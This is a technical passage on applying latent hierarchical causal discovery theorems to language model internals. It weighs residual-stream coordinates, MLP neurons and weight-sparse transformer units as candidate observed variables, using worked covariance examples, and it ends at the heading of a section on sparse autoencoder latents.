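# What can serve as observed variables when latent hierarchy theorems are applied to a residual stream

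## What the theorems require of an observed variable

Causal discovery is the study of how to infer cause and effect from data, but often the most important causes are missing from the data. A psychologist can record a person's answers to a questionnaire, for example, but not the personality trait behind them. The answers are observed variables, and the trait is a latent variable. An observed variable used as evidence about a particular latent variable is called an indicator. Latent hierarchy theorems state conditions under which the observed variables alone determine how many latent variables there are, which observed variables each one affects, and how the latent variables act on one another, even when some of them are several steps above any observed variable.

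A language model's activations appear to carry concepts at several levels of generality. Latent hierarchy theorems could give researchers who study model internals grounds for treating a recovered hierarchy as more than an artefact of the method. To apply one of these theorems, they have to decide what in the model counts as an observed variable.

A transformer, the kind of network behind almost all current language models, handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token position it keeps a vector, usually of several thousand numbers, that starts as an encoding of the token itself. Each layer of the network contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which transforms each position separately. Each block takes the current vector as input and adds its output to that vector.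 The running sum is the residual stream:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the vector on entry to layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of the two blocks. After the last layer, the network converts the sum into probabilities for the next token. Each token therefore has exactly one vector to record at each layer.

Interpretability researchers commonly suppose that a network represents a concept, or feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of these vectors. The recorded vector is then roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. Networks seem to represent far more features than the vector has coordinates, which researchers call superposition, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. For example, three features in a plane can have directions 120 degrees apart. When only one is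 active, with strength 1, the vector's projection onto each of the other two directions is −0.5. Superposition works tolerably well because few features are active on any one token. It also means that a single coordinate of the residual stream usually mixes contributions from many features.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, shallow network that researchers train on recorded vectors to undo this mixing. Its encoder computes $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$. The hidden layer $z$ is much wider than $x$. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero for any given token, using either a penalty or a fixed limit on the number of active units. Each hidden unit is called an SAE latent, and its column of $W_d$ is the direction it represents.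 Anyone with the vector can compute an SAE latent, so despite its name it could serve at most as an observed variable, not as a latent variable in the causal sense.

### The linear hierarchical model

Huang, Low and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints*, set out a model that several later papers build on. Each observed variable $X_i$ and each latent variable $L_j$ is a weighted sum of its parents, meaning its direct causes, plus noise:

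$$X_i = \sum_{L_j \in \mathrm{Pa}(X_i)} b_{ij} L_j + \varepsilon_{X_i}, \qquad L_j = \sum_{L_k \in \mathrm{Pa}(L_j)} c_{jk} L_k + \varepsilon_{L_j}$$

The noise terms are independent of one another. Only latent variables can be parents, so an observed variable never affects a latent variable or another observed variable. Observed variables are therefore the leaves of the graph. The model is hierarchical because a latent variable's children may all be latent.

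Without further restrictions, many different graphs fit the same data. For example, if two latent variables have exactly the same parents and children, one can rotate them into a different pair without changing any covariance among the observed variables. Huang and colleagues therefore impose conditions on the graph, and the central notion is the pure child. A variable is a pure child of a group of latent variables if its parents are exactly that group. According to *Beyond identifiability* (2026), the assumption that pure children exist is one of the most common in the field.

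Huang and colleagues use pure children to define the latent atomic cover, the smallest group of latent variables that rank tests can identify as a unit. A group of $k$ latent variables is a latent atomic cover if it has at least $k+1$ pure children and at least $k+1$ other neighbours, and if it does not split into two smaller groups that meet the same conditions and account for the same children. The other neighbours may be parents or further children, and all of these neighbours and pure children may themselves be latent. A single latent variable needs two pure children and two other neighbours, and a pair needs three of each. If several pure children of a pair depend on only one of its two members, they count as one pure child of the pair, because they provide no separate information about the other member.

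Every latent variable must belong to at least one such cover. Two more conditions restrict how covers may overlap and require extra neighbours for a cover that lies between two others.

The remaining assumption, rank faithfulness, is that whenever a block of the covariance matrix has lower rank than its size allows, the graph's structure is the reason, rather than a coincidence among the coefficients. The assumption fails, for example, if $M = L + \varepsilon_M$ and $X = L - M + \varepsilon_X$. Here $L$ is a parent of $X$, but the two paths from $L$ to $X$ cancel, so $L$ and $X$ have zero covariance. The usual defence of the assumption is that coefficients producing exact cancellations form a set of measure zero. This defence is weaker for a trained network, because gradient descent has adjusted its weights jointly, sometimes in ways that suppress interference.

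Under these conditions Huang and colleagues prove a theorem that links covariances to the graph. Take two sets of observed variables, $A$ and $B$, and let $\Sigma_{A,B}$ be the matrix of covariances between members of one and members of the other. Then

$$\mathrm{rank}(\Sigma_{A,B}) = \min\{|\mathbf{L}| : \mathbf{L} \text{ d-separates } A \text{ from } B\}$$

provided that each set has more members than this rank. A set of latent variables d-separates $A$ from $B$ if it blocks every path in the graph along which dependence could pass, so that once its values are known neither side carries any information about the other.

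Half of the theorem follows from linear algebra. If a set $L$ of $r$ latent variables separates $A$ from $B$, then $\Sigma_{A,B} = \Sigma_{A,L}\,\Sigma_{L,L}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{L,B}$. The middle factor is $r$ by $r$, and a product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors, so $\Sigma_{A,B}$ has rank at most $r$. The other half, that the rank is at least the size of the smallest separating set, follows from rank faithfulness.

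The search procedure applies this result from the bottom up. It begins with $k = 1$ and finds sets of observed variables whose covariances with all the remaining ones have rank 1. It places a latent variable above each such set, merges sets that overlap, and then tries to group the new latent variables too. Because latent variables can't be measured, the procedure uses their observed pure descendants in their place, and a second theorem in the paper shows that this substitution leaves the rank unchanged. When $k = 1$ yields no more groups, the procedure moves to $k = 2$, returning to $k = 1$ after each discovery. Two later passes correct grouping errors caused by the greedy order and determine the edges. With unlimited data, the output is the true graph up to Markov equivalence (except for arrow directions that the data cannot determine) and up to some simplification of redundant latent variables.

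In practice the covariances are estimated from a finite sample, so Huang and colleagues test the rank with canonical correlations, which measure the strongest linear association between the two sets, then the next strongest, and so on. Rank $r$ means that only $r$ of them differ from zero. The test statistic grows in proportion to the number of samples. Activations from language models are easy to record by the million, and with that many samples the test will reject structures that are very nearly right. Suppose that rank 1 almost holds in a test of two indicators against two, with a second canonical correlation of 0.01. The statistic is about 0.1 with a thousand samples and about 100 with a million, while the threshold at the 5 percent level is 3.84.

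### Four indicators of one latent variable

The smallest useful case has one latent variable $L$ and four indicators, $f_i = L + e_i$ for $i$ from 1 to 4. Let $L$ and the noises $e_1$ to $e_4$ be independent, each with variance 1. Every indicator then has variance 2. Any two indicators have covariance 1, because $L$ is all that they share. The covariance matrix between $\{f_1, f_2\}$ and $\{f_3, f_4\}$ is

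$$\Sigma_{\{1,2\},\{3,4\}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with determinant $1 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 1 = 0$. Its rank is 1 where a two-by-two matrix could have rank 2, and $L$ is the one latent variable that separates the pairs. Four indicators divide into two pairs in three ways. All three splits give the same matrix of ones, so all three pass.

The coefficients need not be equal. *Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models* (Silva, Scheines and colleagues, 2006) treats the general case, in which the indicators have coefficients $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_4$. The covariance of indicators $i$ and $j$ is then $\lambda_i\lambda_j\sigma_L^2$, so the products $\sigma_{12}\sigma_{34}$, $\sigma_{13}\sigma_{24}$ and $\sigma_{14}\sigma_{23}$ are all equal. These equalities are the tetrad constraints, which statisticians have used since the early twentieth century. A test needs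 at least four indicators, because three indicators have only three covariances and three coefficients to fit them, which leaves no constraint to check.

Now suppose $f_1$ and $f_2$ measure one latent variable and $f_3$ and $f_4$ measure another, where both latent variables have variance 1 and their correlation $\rho$ satisfies $0 < |\rho| < 1$. The split $\{f_1,f_2\}$ against $\{f_3,f_4\}$ still passes, since all four covariances between the pairs equal $\rho$. The split $\{f_1,f_3\}$ against $\{f_2,f_4\}$ fails because its determinant is $1 - \rho^2$, and the third split fails for the same reason. If only one of the three splits passes, that therefore points to two latent variables.

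A direct effect between indicators produces the same pattern. Suppose there is again a single latent variable $L$, but $f_1$ also affects $f_2$, so that $f_2 = L + 0.5 f_1 + e_2$. The covariance of $f_1$ with $f_2$ rises to 2, that of $f_2$ with $f_3$ or $f_4$ rises to 1.5, and the other covariances stay at 1. The split $\{f_1,f_2\}$ against $\{f_3,f_4\}$ has determinant $1 \cdot 1.5 - 1 \cdot 1.5 = 0$ and passes. The other two splits have determinant $2 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 1.5 = 0.5$ and fail. A researcher who assumed that the indicators do not affect one another would wrongly infer a second latent variable.

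Passing all three splits can also mislead. If $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ measure one latent variable and $f_4$ measures another that correlates with it, the four indicators pass all three splits, because the first latent variable separates them whether or not it is a parent of $f_4$. Silva and colleagues therefore use more indicators before assigning parents. One of their rules uses six indicators, $X_1$ to $X_3$ and $Y_1$ to $Y_3$. If $X_1, X_2, X_3, Y_1$ pass all three splits, and $X_1, Y_1, Y_2, Y_3$ do too, but the split $\{X_1, Y_1\}$ against $\{X_2, Y_2\}$ fails, then $X_1$ and $Y_1$ share no parent.

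### How many indicators the linear theorems need

Silva and colleagues' 2003 procedure required three pure indicators for each latent variable in the true graph. They call that assumption strong and generally untestable, and their 2006 method drops it. The true graph may contain observed variables that have several latent parents or affect one another. The method discards these and returns a model of the remaining variables, in which every latent variable has at least three indicators. The candidate pool can therefore be large and include these impure variables as long as it contains a clean subset, though the method gives no information about latent variables that lack one. It also assumes that no observed variable causes a latent one, and that every variable has its own error term with positive variance.

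Later work on linear models has mostly changed the search method and kept requirements of this kind. In *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models*, Ng, Dong and colleagues (2024) replace the sequence of rank tests with a score for each whole graph, which rewards fit to the covariance matrix and penalises complexity. The gain is largest in small samples. With 100 samples from models in which each indicator has a single latent parent, their method reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.99 for the recovered edges, against 0.50 for Huang and colleagues' procedure. Their guarantees cover linear models with Gaussian noise and assume either three measured children for each latent variable or the atomic covers of the 2022 theorem.

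There are soon too many graphs to score them all. Dong, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Score-Based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Causal Models*, count more than $3 \times 10^8$ admissible graphs over 10 observed variables and $2 \times 10^{13}$ over 11. Their greedy search avoids scoring every graph, but it too assumes linear relations and Gaussian noise, and it requires each group of $k$ latent variables to have at least $2k$ observed children whose parents are exactly that group. This last requirement restricts the possible hierarchies, because every group must act directly on observed variables, whereas Huang and colleagues let an upper-level latent variable have only latent children.

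One theorem, in *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023), relaxes the ban on effects between observed variables and also lets them cause latent variables. This rank theorem, taken from earlier work in algebraic statistics, counts variables that block treks instead of variables that d-separate. A trek between two variables is a pair of directed paths from a common source, one ending at each variable. The relations must still be linear, rank faithfulness must hold, and the graph must have enough pure children and neighbours for each cover. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (2026) applies this theorem and repeats both the cover and the faithfulness conditions. It adds that a latent variable found this way is identified "only through the items it reaches", so the choice of observed variables determines which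 latent variables can be found.

### Nonlinear relations

Transformers are nonlinear, so a theorem that doesn't assume linearity seems the natural one to apply. *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives the first such theorem for recovering both the graph and the latent variables. In its model, each variable, which may be a vector, is a differentiable function of its parents and its own noise. Every latent variable must have at least two pure children, and no directed path can run between siblings (variables that share a parent).

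The proof uses a model with two observed variables, $v_1 = g_1(z, s_1)$ and $v_2 = g_2(z, s_2)$, in which $z$ is the part they share. Kong and colleagues show that a generative model of this form that matches the joint distribution of $v_1$ and $v_2$ recovers $z$ up to an invertible transformation. To apply this to a hierarchy, they set $v_1$ to one observed variable and $v_2$ to all the others, so that $z$ is the parents of $v_1$. They then repeat the step on the recovered variables to move up the hierarchy level by level.

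Two pure children per latent variable is fewer than the linear theorems require, but it still implies a minimum number of observed variables. No variable can be a pure child of two latent variables, so a graph with $n$ latent variables contains at least $2n$ pure children. Some latent variable has no parent, so at most $n - 1$ of these children are latent and at least $n + 1$ are observed.

The condition that Kong and colleagues call information conservation is stricter. It requires every latent variable and every noise term to be a differentiable function of all the observed variables together. The four-indicator example violates this condition because four observed numbers cannot determine its five independent sources, $L$ and $e_1$ to $e_4$. The theorem therefore does not cover an ordinary questionnaire, in which each indicator is a scalar with its own noise.

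Kong and colleagues nevertheless ran their algorithm on a personality questionnaire, with six questions for each of five traits and about 19,500 responses per question. It grouped questions about the same trait together at the first level, although some questions joined no group. In their second real dataset, the observed variables were vectors. They cropped each image of a handwritten digit in two ways and rotated each crop independently in two ways, which gave four views of the digit. A pretrained network reduced each view to a vector of 64 numbers, which served as one observed variable, so the method had four observed variables for every digit. Estimates from two views of the same crop predicted each other with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.78, compared with 0.42 to 0.53 for views of different crops.

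*Differentiable Causal Discovery for Latent Hierarchical Causal Models* (Prashant, Ng and colleagues, 2024) removes the information-conservation condition. It replaces the covariance matrix with the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives, of $E[y \mid x]$, the expected value of one set of observed variables given another. The Jacobian's rank equals the size of the smallest set of latent variables that separates the two sets. The base example meets the paper's requirements if its variables are also assumed to be Gaussian. The best prediction of $f_3$ from $f_1$ and $f_2$ is then $(f_1 + f_2)/3$, and the same holds for $f_4$, so all four derivatives are 1/3 and the rank is 1.

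The requirement of two pure children remains, as does the rule that measured variables have no children. All measured descendants of a latent variable must be the same number of steps below it. There must also be a function of the observed variables that has no more outputs than there are latent variables and preserves all the information the observed variables contain about those latent variables. In the example, the sum $f_1 + f_2$ does this for $L$.

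On simulated graphs, Prashant and colleagues' method reached F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.97, compared with 0.61 to 0.79 for Kong and colleagues' method. Prashant and colleagues also learned a graph with 62 latent variables from images of digits, using a convolutional decoder between the lowest level of the graph and the pixels. The decoder reduces the number of measured variables the causal model has to handle. However, the variables at the lowest level are then learned in training, whereas the theorem takes them as given. There is also no true graph to check the result against.

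The most recent of these criteria, from *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), uses the cross-Hessian, the matrix obtained by differentiating the log joint density of two sets of observed variables once with respect to each set. Its rank equals the number of latent variables in the smallest separating set. In the Gaussian version of the example, every entry of the cross-Hessian between $\{f_1,f_2\}$ and $\{f_3,f_4\}$ is 1/5, so the rank is again 1.

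The theorems assume that the density is positive and smooth, which excludes a variable that takes one exact value on a large share of samples. They also assume that the log-density of the observed variables given the latent variables has first derivatives, taken with respect to the observed variables, that are linear in the latent variables up to a constant. This holds for some nonlinear measurements, such as $X = \exp(Z + \varepsilon)$ with Gaussian noise, and Li and colleagues bound the error when it holds only approximately. A non-degeneracy condition ensures that each set of indicators responds to every direction in which the latent variables can vary.

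Li and colleagues' discovery procedure further restricts the observed variables to pure indicators, which have at most one latent parent, no observed parents and no correlated noise. They prove that the procedure recovers the relations among latent variables if its first stage has sorted the indicators into the right clusters, but they do not prove that the first stage does so. In simulations that met the purity condition and had at most ten latent variables, the method averaged an F1 of 0.97 on the latent graph, against 0.44 for the method of Prashant and colleagues.

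Some other theorems require less structure but more kinds of data. If the latent mechanisms differ across known environments, those differences can partly replace the pure children that other theorems require. *Beyond identifiability* develops this alternative. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a survey, describes one such result for linear Gaussian latent variables, which requires sufficiently rich variation and a reference condition under which the causal influences vanish. Another group of theorems assumes a single high-dimensional observation and places conditions on the map that generates it.

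### The checklist

Six requirements are common enough in these theorems that any proposed observed variable in a language model should be checked against them. Some theorems relax one or more of these requirements, but they then need stronger assumptions elsewhere or prove weaker results.

1. There are several separate variables. A vector can count as one observed variable under Kong and colleagues' theorem, but others must stand beside it. Cutting one vector into pieces produces separate variables only if the pieces relate to the latent variables in the way that the graph assumes.

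2. Each variable has noise of its own. Suppose that a third quantity is exactly $f_1 + f_2$. The three together then have a covariance matrix of rank at most 2 with any other set, whatever the causal graph, and a rank test will credit latent variables with what is only arithmetic. Activations are a fixed function of the text, so anything that plays the part of noise has to come from variation in the text.

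3. The variables do not act on one another. An effect of $f_1$ on $f_2$ can look exactly like an additional latent variable. Dong and colleagues' 2023 theorem tolerates such effects in linear models, but only if the graph still has enough pure children and neighbours.

4. Each variable has few enough parents. A rank of $r$ shows up only between sets with more than $r$ members each. If a hundred latent variables act on every candidate with unrelated coefficients, no test between sets of a hundred or fewer will find a drop in rank.

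5. Every latent variable, or every small group of them, has enough indicators. Depending on the theorem this means two pure children, three, or $k+1$ with as many further neighbours for a group of $k$. It applies to each concept that the hierarchy is to contain, so a large total number of variables does not settle the matter.

6. The samples are comparable and repeated. A covariance is an average over many draws in which $f_1$ is the same quantity each time and depends on $L$ in the same way. The tests also treat the draws as independent. Ten thousand tokens from a single novel are not ten thousand independent draws, and a rank test that counts them as such will overstate its own certainty.

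## Neurons and residual coordinates as observed variables

The residual stream is a list of numbers, so the simplest choice is to treat each number, or coordinate, as an observed variable. Pythia-160m, a small open language model often used in interpretability research, has 768 coordinates per token at each layer. The neurons in its MLP blocks also have single values that one can record, but they lie outside the stream and behave differently from its coordinates.

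If features are directions, the recorded vector and its coordinates are

$$x = \sum_j f_j d_j, \qquad x_i = \sum_j D_{ij} f_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the value of feature $j$ on a given token, $d_j$ is its direction, and $D_{ij}$ is entry $i$ of that direction. The parents of a coordinate are therefore the features whose directions have a nonzero entry there. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) puts this equation inside a causal graph, with the feature values as the hidden cause and the activation vector as the effect. The feature values have no causes in that graph, but a latent hierarchy would add causes above them.

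If feature directions were random, they would have no zero entries, so every feature would be a parent of every coordinate. Coordinates would have many parents even if the directions had as few nonzero entries as possible. Suppose Pythia-160m represents 6,144 features, eight times its number of coordinates, and no two lie along the same line. (Nobody knows the true number, but researchers often train SAEs of this relative width.) At most 768 features can then lie along a coordinate axis, and each of the other 5,376 has at least two nonzero entries, so the average coordinate has at least 15 parents.

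Coordinates could fit into a hierarchy in two ways. If the features are the lowest level of latent variables, each feature needs several coordinates as pure children. If each coordinate stands in for one feature, the features are in effect measured, and the latent variables are the broader concepts behind them. Coordinates that mix several features undermine both options, because such a coordinate is neither a pure child of one feature nor a stand-in for one.

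### One shared feature

Take the base example, in which $f_1$ to $f_4$ have a common cause $L$ and each has its own noise, and let the $f_i$ be features. If each coordinate carried exactly one feature, so that $x_i = f_i$, all three splits would pass as before. Now let $f_3$ contribute to the first coordinate as well:

$$x_1 = f_1 + f_3, \quad x_2 = f_2, \quad x_3 = f_3, \quad x_4 = f_4$$

The covariance of $x_1$ with $x_3$ is the covariance of $f_1$ with $f_3$ plus the variance of $f_3$, which makes $1 + 2 = 3$. The covariance of $x_1$ with $x_4$ is 2, and those of $x_2$ with $x_3$ and $x_4$ remain 1. Hence

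$$\Sigma_{\{1,2\},\{3,4\}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with determinant $3 - 2 = 1$. The rank is 2, so the test reports two latent variables where there is one.

The extra rank comes from the noise of $f_3$. Since $x_1 = 2L + e_1 + e_3$ and $x_3 = L + e_3$, the noise $e_3$ appears on both sides of the split, and the two sides remain dependent even when $L$ is known. If $e_3$ reached only one coordinate, it would add to that coordinate's variance and to no covariance. The rank theorem still holds, because separating the pairs takes both $L$ and $f_3$. The mistake is to read the rank as a count of broader concepts, and checking the other splits doesn't expose it. The split $\{x_1, x_3\}$ against $\{x_2, x_4\}$ passes and the remaining one fails, which is the pattern that two latent variables would produce.

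Even slight mixing is enough for a rank test to detect. If $x_1 = f_1 + c f_3$, the determinant is exactly $c$, and for small $c$ the second canonical correlation is about $c/2$. With $c = 0.02$, that correlation is about 0.01, and a rank test on a million samples easily rejects the hypothesis that it is zero. A feature spread evenly over 768 coordinates has entries of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. All entries in such a stream are roughly this size, so no coordinate has a dominant feature either.

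### Whether larger covers can absorb the mixing

The linear theorems do not require each observed variable to have a single parent. So if every feature feeds every coordinate, one could arguably treat all $n$ features as a single atomic cover, as defined in *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints*, with every coordinate as its pure child.

The residual stream has too few coordinates. In a model with only one level of latent variables, the $n+1$ pure children and $n+1$ further neighbours of such a cover must all be measured variables, so the model needs at least $2n+2$ of them. For 6,144 features that is 12,290, sixteen times as many coordinates as Pythia-160m has. Higher levels would help only a little, because broader concepts could serve as some of the further neighbours, but the 6,145 pure children would still have to be coordinates.

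The same limit applies to the rank tests. The largest balanced test compares 384 coordinates with the other 384. The covariance matrix between the halves has rank at most 384, and it would have that rank if there were no structure to find. This test can therefore detect at most 383 separating latent variables, however much text one records.

Only a few features are active on any one token, but this sparsity does not help the tests, because a covariance averages over all the tokens in the sample and so includes every feature that is ever active. A researcher could choose text in which fewer than 384 features vary, such as sentences built from a single template, but the best possible outcome would then be one cover with up to 383 members. These members all have the same children and so cannot be distinguished by their covariances, which means the researcher could use the tests to count the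 features but not to find which of them share a cause.

### Rotating the stream

The choice of these 768 numbers as the variables, rather than some other 768, also needs justification. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain that attention and MLP blocks read from the stream and write to it only through matrices. One can rotate the stream to $x' = Rx$, replace each reading matrix $W$ by $WR^\top$, and multiply each writing matrix by $R$. Every block then receives the same input as before, because $WR^\top R x = Wx$. The only complication is layer normalisation, a rescaling step whose usual form depends slightly on the coordinates. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a form that does not depend on them, without reducing performance.

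A rank test is not indifferent to such a rotation. In the base example, let each coordinate carry one feature and raise the variance of $e_3$ from 1 to 3. The covariances between indicators are still all 1, so all three splits pass. Now rotate the plane of the first and third coordinates by 45 degrees:

$$x_1' = \frac{f_1 + f_3}{\sqrt2}, \qquad x_3' = \frac{f_3 - f_1}{\sqrt2}$$

The matrix between $\{x_1', x_2\}$ and $\{x_3', x_4\}$ has rows $(1, \sqrt2)$ and $(0, 1)$ and determinant 1, so the split now fails. With equal noise variances, the noise contributions would cancel and the split would pass. The network computes the same function before and after the change of coordinates, so coordinates can be pure only if training happens to align features with them.

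Training treats some coordinates specially. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer had extreme values, above 6 in magnitude. They also measured kurtosis, which indicates how heavy a distribution's tails are. Kurtosis should be 3 if features point in random directions, but it was far higher in the trained model. It fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the recorded vectors.

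These outlier dimensions seem to be a by-product of the optimiser. Elhage and colleagues trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. The models performed as well as the original, and the stream's kurtosis stayed near 3. They suspected Adam, the standard optimiser, which scales the update of each weight separately. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer LM residual stream* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) found no special coordinates in a small model trained with plain gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced a version of Adam that scales updates in a rotated basis, which practically eliminated the outliers. A trained network may still depend on its outlier dimensions. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling a few of them, less than 0.0001 percent of the parameters, significantly disrupts models of the BERT family.

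Whether an outlier dimension is a good indicator depends on how many features contribute to it, not on how large its values are. Making a coordinate twenty times larger multiplies one row of the covariance matrix by twenty without changing the matrix's rank.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) is a better guide to ordinary coordinates. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues studied 12 models, including Pythia-160m, using other models' coordinates, brain recordings and linguistic features as targets. They matched each unit of a target to the single coordinate that correlated with it best, then scored the match on new data. For other models' coordinates, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the gap was positive for all 12 model pairs. For linguistic features such as grammaticality or the pleasantness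 of a word, the original coordinates had an average advantage of between 0.02 and 0.05.

The coordinates are not arbitrary, but they are far from pure. The best rotation De Varda and colleagues found aligned with the linguistic features much better than the original coordinates did, and this single rotation served all 16 feature tasks about equally well. Rotating the stream before testing it would not solve the counting problem, however, because any rotation of 768 coordinates yields 768 coordinates.

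### MLP neurons

A neuron, in the sense used here, is one entry of the vector inside an MLP block:

$$m = \varphi(W_{\text{in}}x + b)$$

The function $\varphi$ applies to each entry separately, so the block depends on the basis in which the neurons are written. For example, ReLU turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If one first rotates $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees to $(\sqrt2, 0)$, ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. Rotating the neurons therefore changes what the network computes, unlike rotating the stream.

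Pythia-160m has 3,072 neurons in each layer, four times the number of residual coordinates. By the count above, they could support a one-level cover of at most 1,535 features. Pooling all twelve layers gives 36,864 neurons, but those in early layers affect those in later ones. Neurons do not depend linearly on features, so the linear theorems fit them only approximately. ReLU neurons are also exactly zero on many tokens, which the theorem of Li and colleagues excludes. Finally, the neurons in a layer have no noise of their own, since all 3,072 are functions of the same 768 coordinates.

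Many neurons don't track a single feature, though one that did would be a reasonable stand-in for it. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several distinct concepts, as widespread. Its method sorts the inputs that activate a neuron into clusters by meaning and revises the explanation of each cluster. The resulting explanations correlated significantly better with the neuron's activations than explanations written in one pass.

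Standard polysemanticity scores probably overstate how polysemantic neurons are. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applies these scores to text containing ambiguous words. About 57 percent of the input pairs that activate a neuron flagged as polysemantic share a word form, such as "bank" in a sentence about rivers and one about money. A neuron that responds to "bank" in every sense has one parent if the hierarchy includes word forms and several if it includes only meanings, so whether a neuron is pure depends partly on which latent variables the researcher assumes.

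A minority of neurons look more promising as observed variables. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for pairs of neurons, one from each of two separately trained models, that are each other's closest match. In language models with about 40 thousand to 2 million neurons, the number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many matched ones, so their share falls to a fifth of what it was. The matched neurons became more selective with scale, while the rest remained mixed. For language models, selectivity was measured from the words a neuron promotes, which is only indirect evidence about what causes its activation. One matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B picked out JavaScript from a collection of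 code in several languages with an F1 score of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also fired on JavaScript scored 0.09.

Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of limited capacity. Each feature has an importance $w_r$, which falls off as a power of its rank, $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$. Its isolation $s_r$ compares the feature's contribution to its best neuron with the contributions of all other features there. The network maximises

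$$\sum_r w_r \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\kappa$ is a constant. In the solution, $s_r = (r_0/r)^\beta - 1$ for features ranked above a cutoff $r_0$, and zero for the rest. The number of well-isolated features grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, more slowly than the number of neurons.

If this is right, each well-isolated feature has its own neuron, and the many less important features have none. One neuron per feature is enough if the neuron is treated as the feature and the latent variables are broader concepts, but if the feature itself is latent, the theorems require it to have at least two pure children. Either way, a hierarchy built on these neurons would leave out whatever the network represents only in superposition.

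The strongest recent case for neurons comes from circuit tracing, which looks for the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP block's output, whose entries are residual coordinates, which supports treating neurons separately from the stream. With a better method for scoring each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost completely, on a par with SAE latents.

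Arora and colleagues also studied the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons and sorted 23 that had informative descriptions into six groups. Two neurons represented Texas and four promoted naming a capital. Across 50 such questions, adjusting just one of those four switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

Two neurons associated with Texas are in layers 6 and 21, so the earlier one may well influence the later one. If both are treated as indicators of one latent variable, that direct effect can imitate an extra latent variable. A small circuit also doesn't guarantee pure children, because it means only that few neurons matter for one task, while a pure child must have few causes across all the text in the sample. For example, a neuron can be essential to verb agreement and still respond to a dozen unrelated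 things elsewhere.

### Transformers trained with sparse weights

Another option is to train a network whose neurons have fewer causes. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every update. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few residual coordinates, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many of them. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

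Gao and colleagues describe the complete circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark. One neuron responds to an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Both neurons are easy to understand, but neither would be a pure child of "double quote". If $a$ and $b$ indicate double and single quotes, the neurons are roughly $a + b$ and $a - b$, so each has both $a$ and $b$ as parents.

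Some theorems require three indicators. In a circuit for counting nested brackets, the embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual coordinates. If nothing else writes to these coordinates, they are exact multiples of one another with no separate noise, so they provide only one distinct measurement.

Gao and colleagues report that some of the units they checked have a single meaning across the whole training distribution. On harder tasks, concepts still spread over several units that also have other functions. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one MLP weight at a time to zero and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. When they checked the rules on new text, the rules held up for 15 percent of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6 percent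 in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models.

Sparse weights therefore bring neurons closer to having one parent, although most of the surviving weights still have no simple description, in some cases because they have so little effect. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times the computation of a dense model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps between the two, but they describe the results as preliminary.

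The sparsity that makes these neurons purer also discourages the network from using more neurons for a concept than necessary, while the theorems require two or three clean indicators for each latent variable. Neurons in a sparse model are therefore more promising as stand-ins for features than as indicators of them. The indicators of a broader concept would then be several neurons, each tracking a different narrower concept beneath it. Gao and colleagues have released their models' weights, so one could use rank tests to look for such groups directly.

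## Sparse autoencoder latents from one layer as observed variables

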